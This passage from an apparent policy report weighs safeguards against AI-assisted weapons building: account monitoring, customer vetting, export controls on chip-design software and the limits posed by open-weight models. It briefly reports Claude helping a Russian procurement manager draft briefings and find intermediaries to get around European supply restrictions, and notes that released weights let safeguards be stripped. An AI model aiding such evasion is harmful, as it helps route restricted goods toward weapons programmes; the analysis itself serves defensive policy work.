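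Filtering requests one at a time is also a poor defence against skilled groups, because the danger may come from the combination of requests, as it did with the Russian procurement manager. Account monitoring covers the whole pattern of requests over weeks, and customer checks establish who is making them. Google's framework lists user verification and account moderation among its possible safeguards. Anthropic has planned a system that adjusts safeguards for vetted customers based on how trustworthy they are and what they want to do.

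For a large aerospace firm, vetting could be less of a burden than constant false alarms. Vetting is harder on a student, a hobbyist or a two-person start-up with no institution to vouch for them. They also gain the most from AI that widens access, so strict customer checks would take away some of its best effects. Monitoring also intrudes on privacy, since companies often do not want anyone reading their unreleased designs.

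Customer checks also depend on the seller's own staff. Cadence, which sells chip-design (EDA) software, sold restricted tools to China's National University of Defense Technology between 2015 and 2021. Some of the sales went through an alias for the university, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. Cadence Design Systems Inc*. The Bureau of Industry and Security reports that, in a settlement with the agency, Cadence admitted that employees of its Chinese subsidiary had knowingly transferred technology to organisations that develop supercomputers for China's military and nuclear weapons programmes. The Department of Justice announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty and pay more than $140 million. A better identity check would not have helped much, because the sellers knew who the customer was.

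### Controls on materials and tools

A group's chance of success is the product of its chances at each stage, so a government can offset AI's help at one stage by making another stage harder. In the invented example, AI raised a skilled group's chance of success from 8.8% to 23.5%. Controls that cut its chance of making the device from 70% to about 26% would bring its overall chance back to 8.8%. These controls would work whichever AI model the group used, and even if it used none.

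Controls on materials can be evaded, but they make buying harder. The Russian procurement manager used Claude to write briefings acknowledging that European rules blocked direct supply, and to look for intermediaries in other countries. Using intermediaries adds fees and delays, and involves more people who might talk. AI makes some of this paperwork easier, so governments may need to rely less on tedium to deter evasion and more on checking where goods end up. Controls also burden legitimate buyers with licensing requirements and waiting times. Small drones use motors and circuit boards found in many ordinary products, so controls strict enough to stop a weapons builder would also stop much of the drone hobby and a good part of the industry.

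Governments can also restrict the design tools. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department sent letters to Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens requiring licences to sell chip-design software to China. Kirkland & Ellis (2025), a law firm, describes them as "is informed" letters, which impose extra licence rules on the company that receives them. Officials can therefore act quickly, without first writing a regulation for the whole industry. Ignoring a letter is treated like breaking any other export licence rule. The letters had a wide reach because the three companies together hold more than 70% of the Chinese market, according to MLex's *US lifts China export curbs on Synopsys, Siemens, Cadence software* (2025).

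The restriction lasted less than six weeks. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Rescinds Is-Informed Letter Restrictions for Chip Design, Energy Companies* (2025) reports that Cadence's letter was dated 23 May, and Synopsys (2025) announced on 2 July that the department had withdrawn its letter with immediate effect. Bloomberg Law's *Chip Design Software Makers Win US Reprieve in China Trade Deal* (2025) reports that the withdrawal was part of a trade deal in which both countries eased restrictions on important technologies. Trivium China (2025), a research firm, thought the ban had looked like a negotiating tactic, because keeping it would have disproportionately disrupted Chinese chip designers.

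Six weeks is too short to show whether the ban would have slowed any military project, because a chip takes much longer to design and engineers may have been able to keep using software they had already installed. Such a control is hard to sustain because of its breadth. This one affected every chip designer in China who needed the products, whether for a washing machine or a radar, and American suppliers lost sales. A ban on named military customers does much less harm to everyone else, but it can fail for years, as Cadence's sales to the university show.

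Restricting professional electronic design automation (EDA) software hinders one kind of builder, a state that wants advanced chips, because it needs the best tools and has few places to get them. A novice designing a simple chip can use free layout software, as Hsu did, and a group building rockets can buy ordinary chips. The AI agent matters more to these builders, and a government could restrict access to the agent instead, but only while a company controls that access.

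### When anyone can download the model

When someone runs an open-weight model privately, the developer has no account to monitor or close. According to Google's framework, releasing a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, may also allow people to remove its safeguards. In these cases, only the remedies above that act on materials, manufacture, testing or other tools still work.

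Open-weight models also weaken the case for protecting other models. Under Google's framework, releasing a model adds little risk if similarly capable models are already public and have few protections. The EU code exempts a model from its commitment on security against theft if the model is less capable than at least one that anyone can download, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. Each rule is reasonable for a single model, because restricting it adds little protection when a comparable or better one is freely available. Together, though, the rules allow the least careful of the leading developers to lower the standard for the rest. Anthropic separates its own plans from its recommendations to the industry for a similar reason. It argues that if careful developers paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace.

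How long safeguards on the leading models can delay misuse depends on the task and how far open-weight models lag behind on it. If Kimi K3's uneven results in Anthropic's drone tests are representative, the safeguards might delay misuse considerably for difficult guidance software but hardly at all for simpler tasks.

Skilled groups will probably benefit first from an open-weight model, because running a large one privately requires expensive computers and someone who can maintain them. Novices can rent access from a hosting company, but the company could apply its own checks. A group with its own computers avoids these checks, and if it also has a workshop and somewhere to test, its suppliers may be the only outsiders who could notice what it is building.
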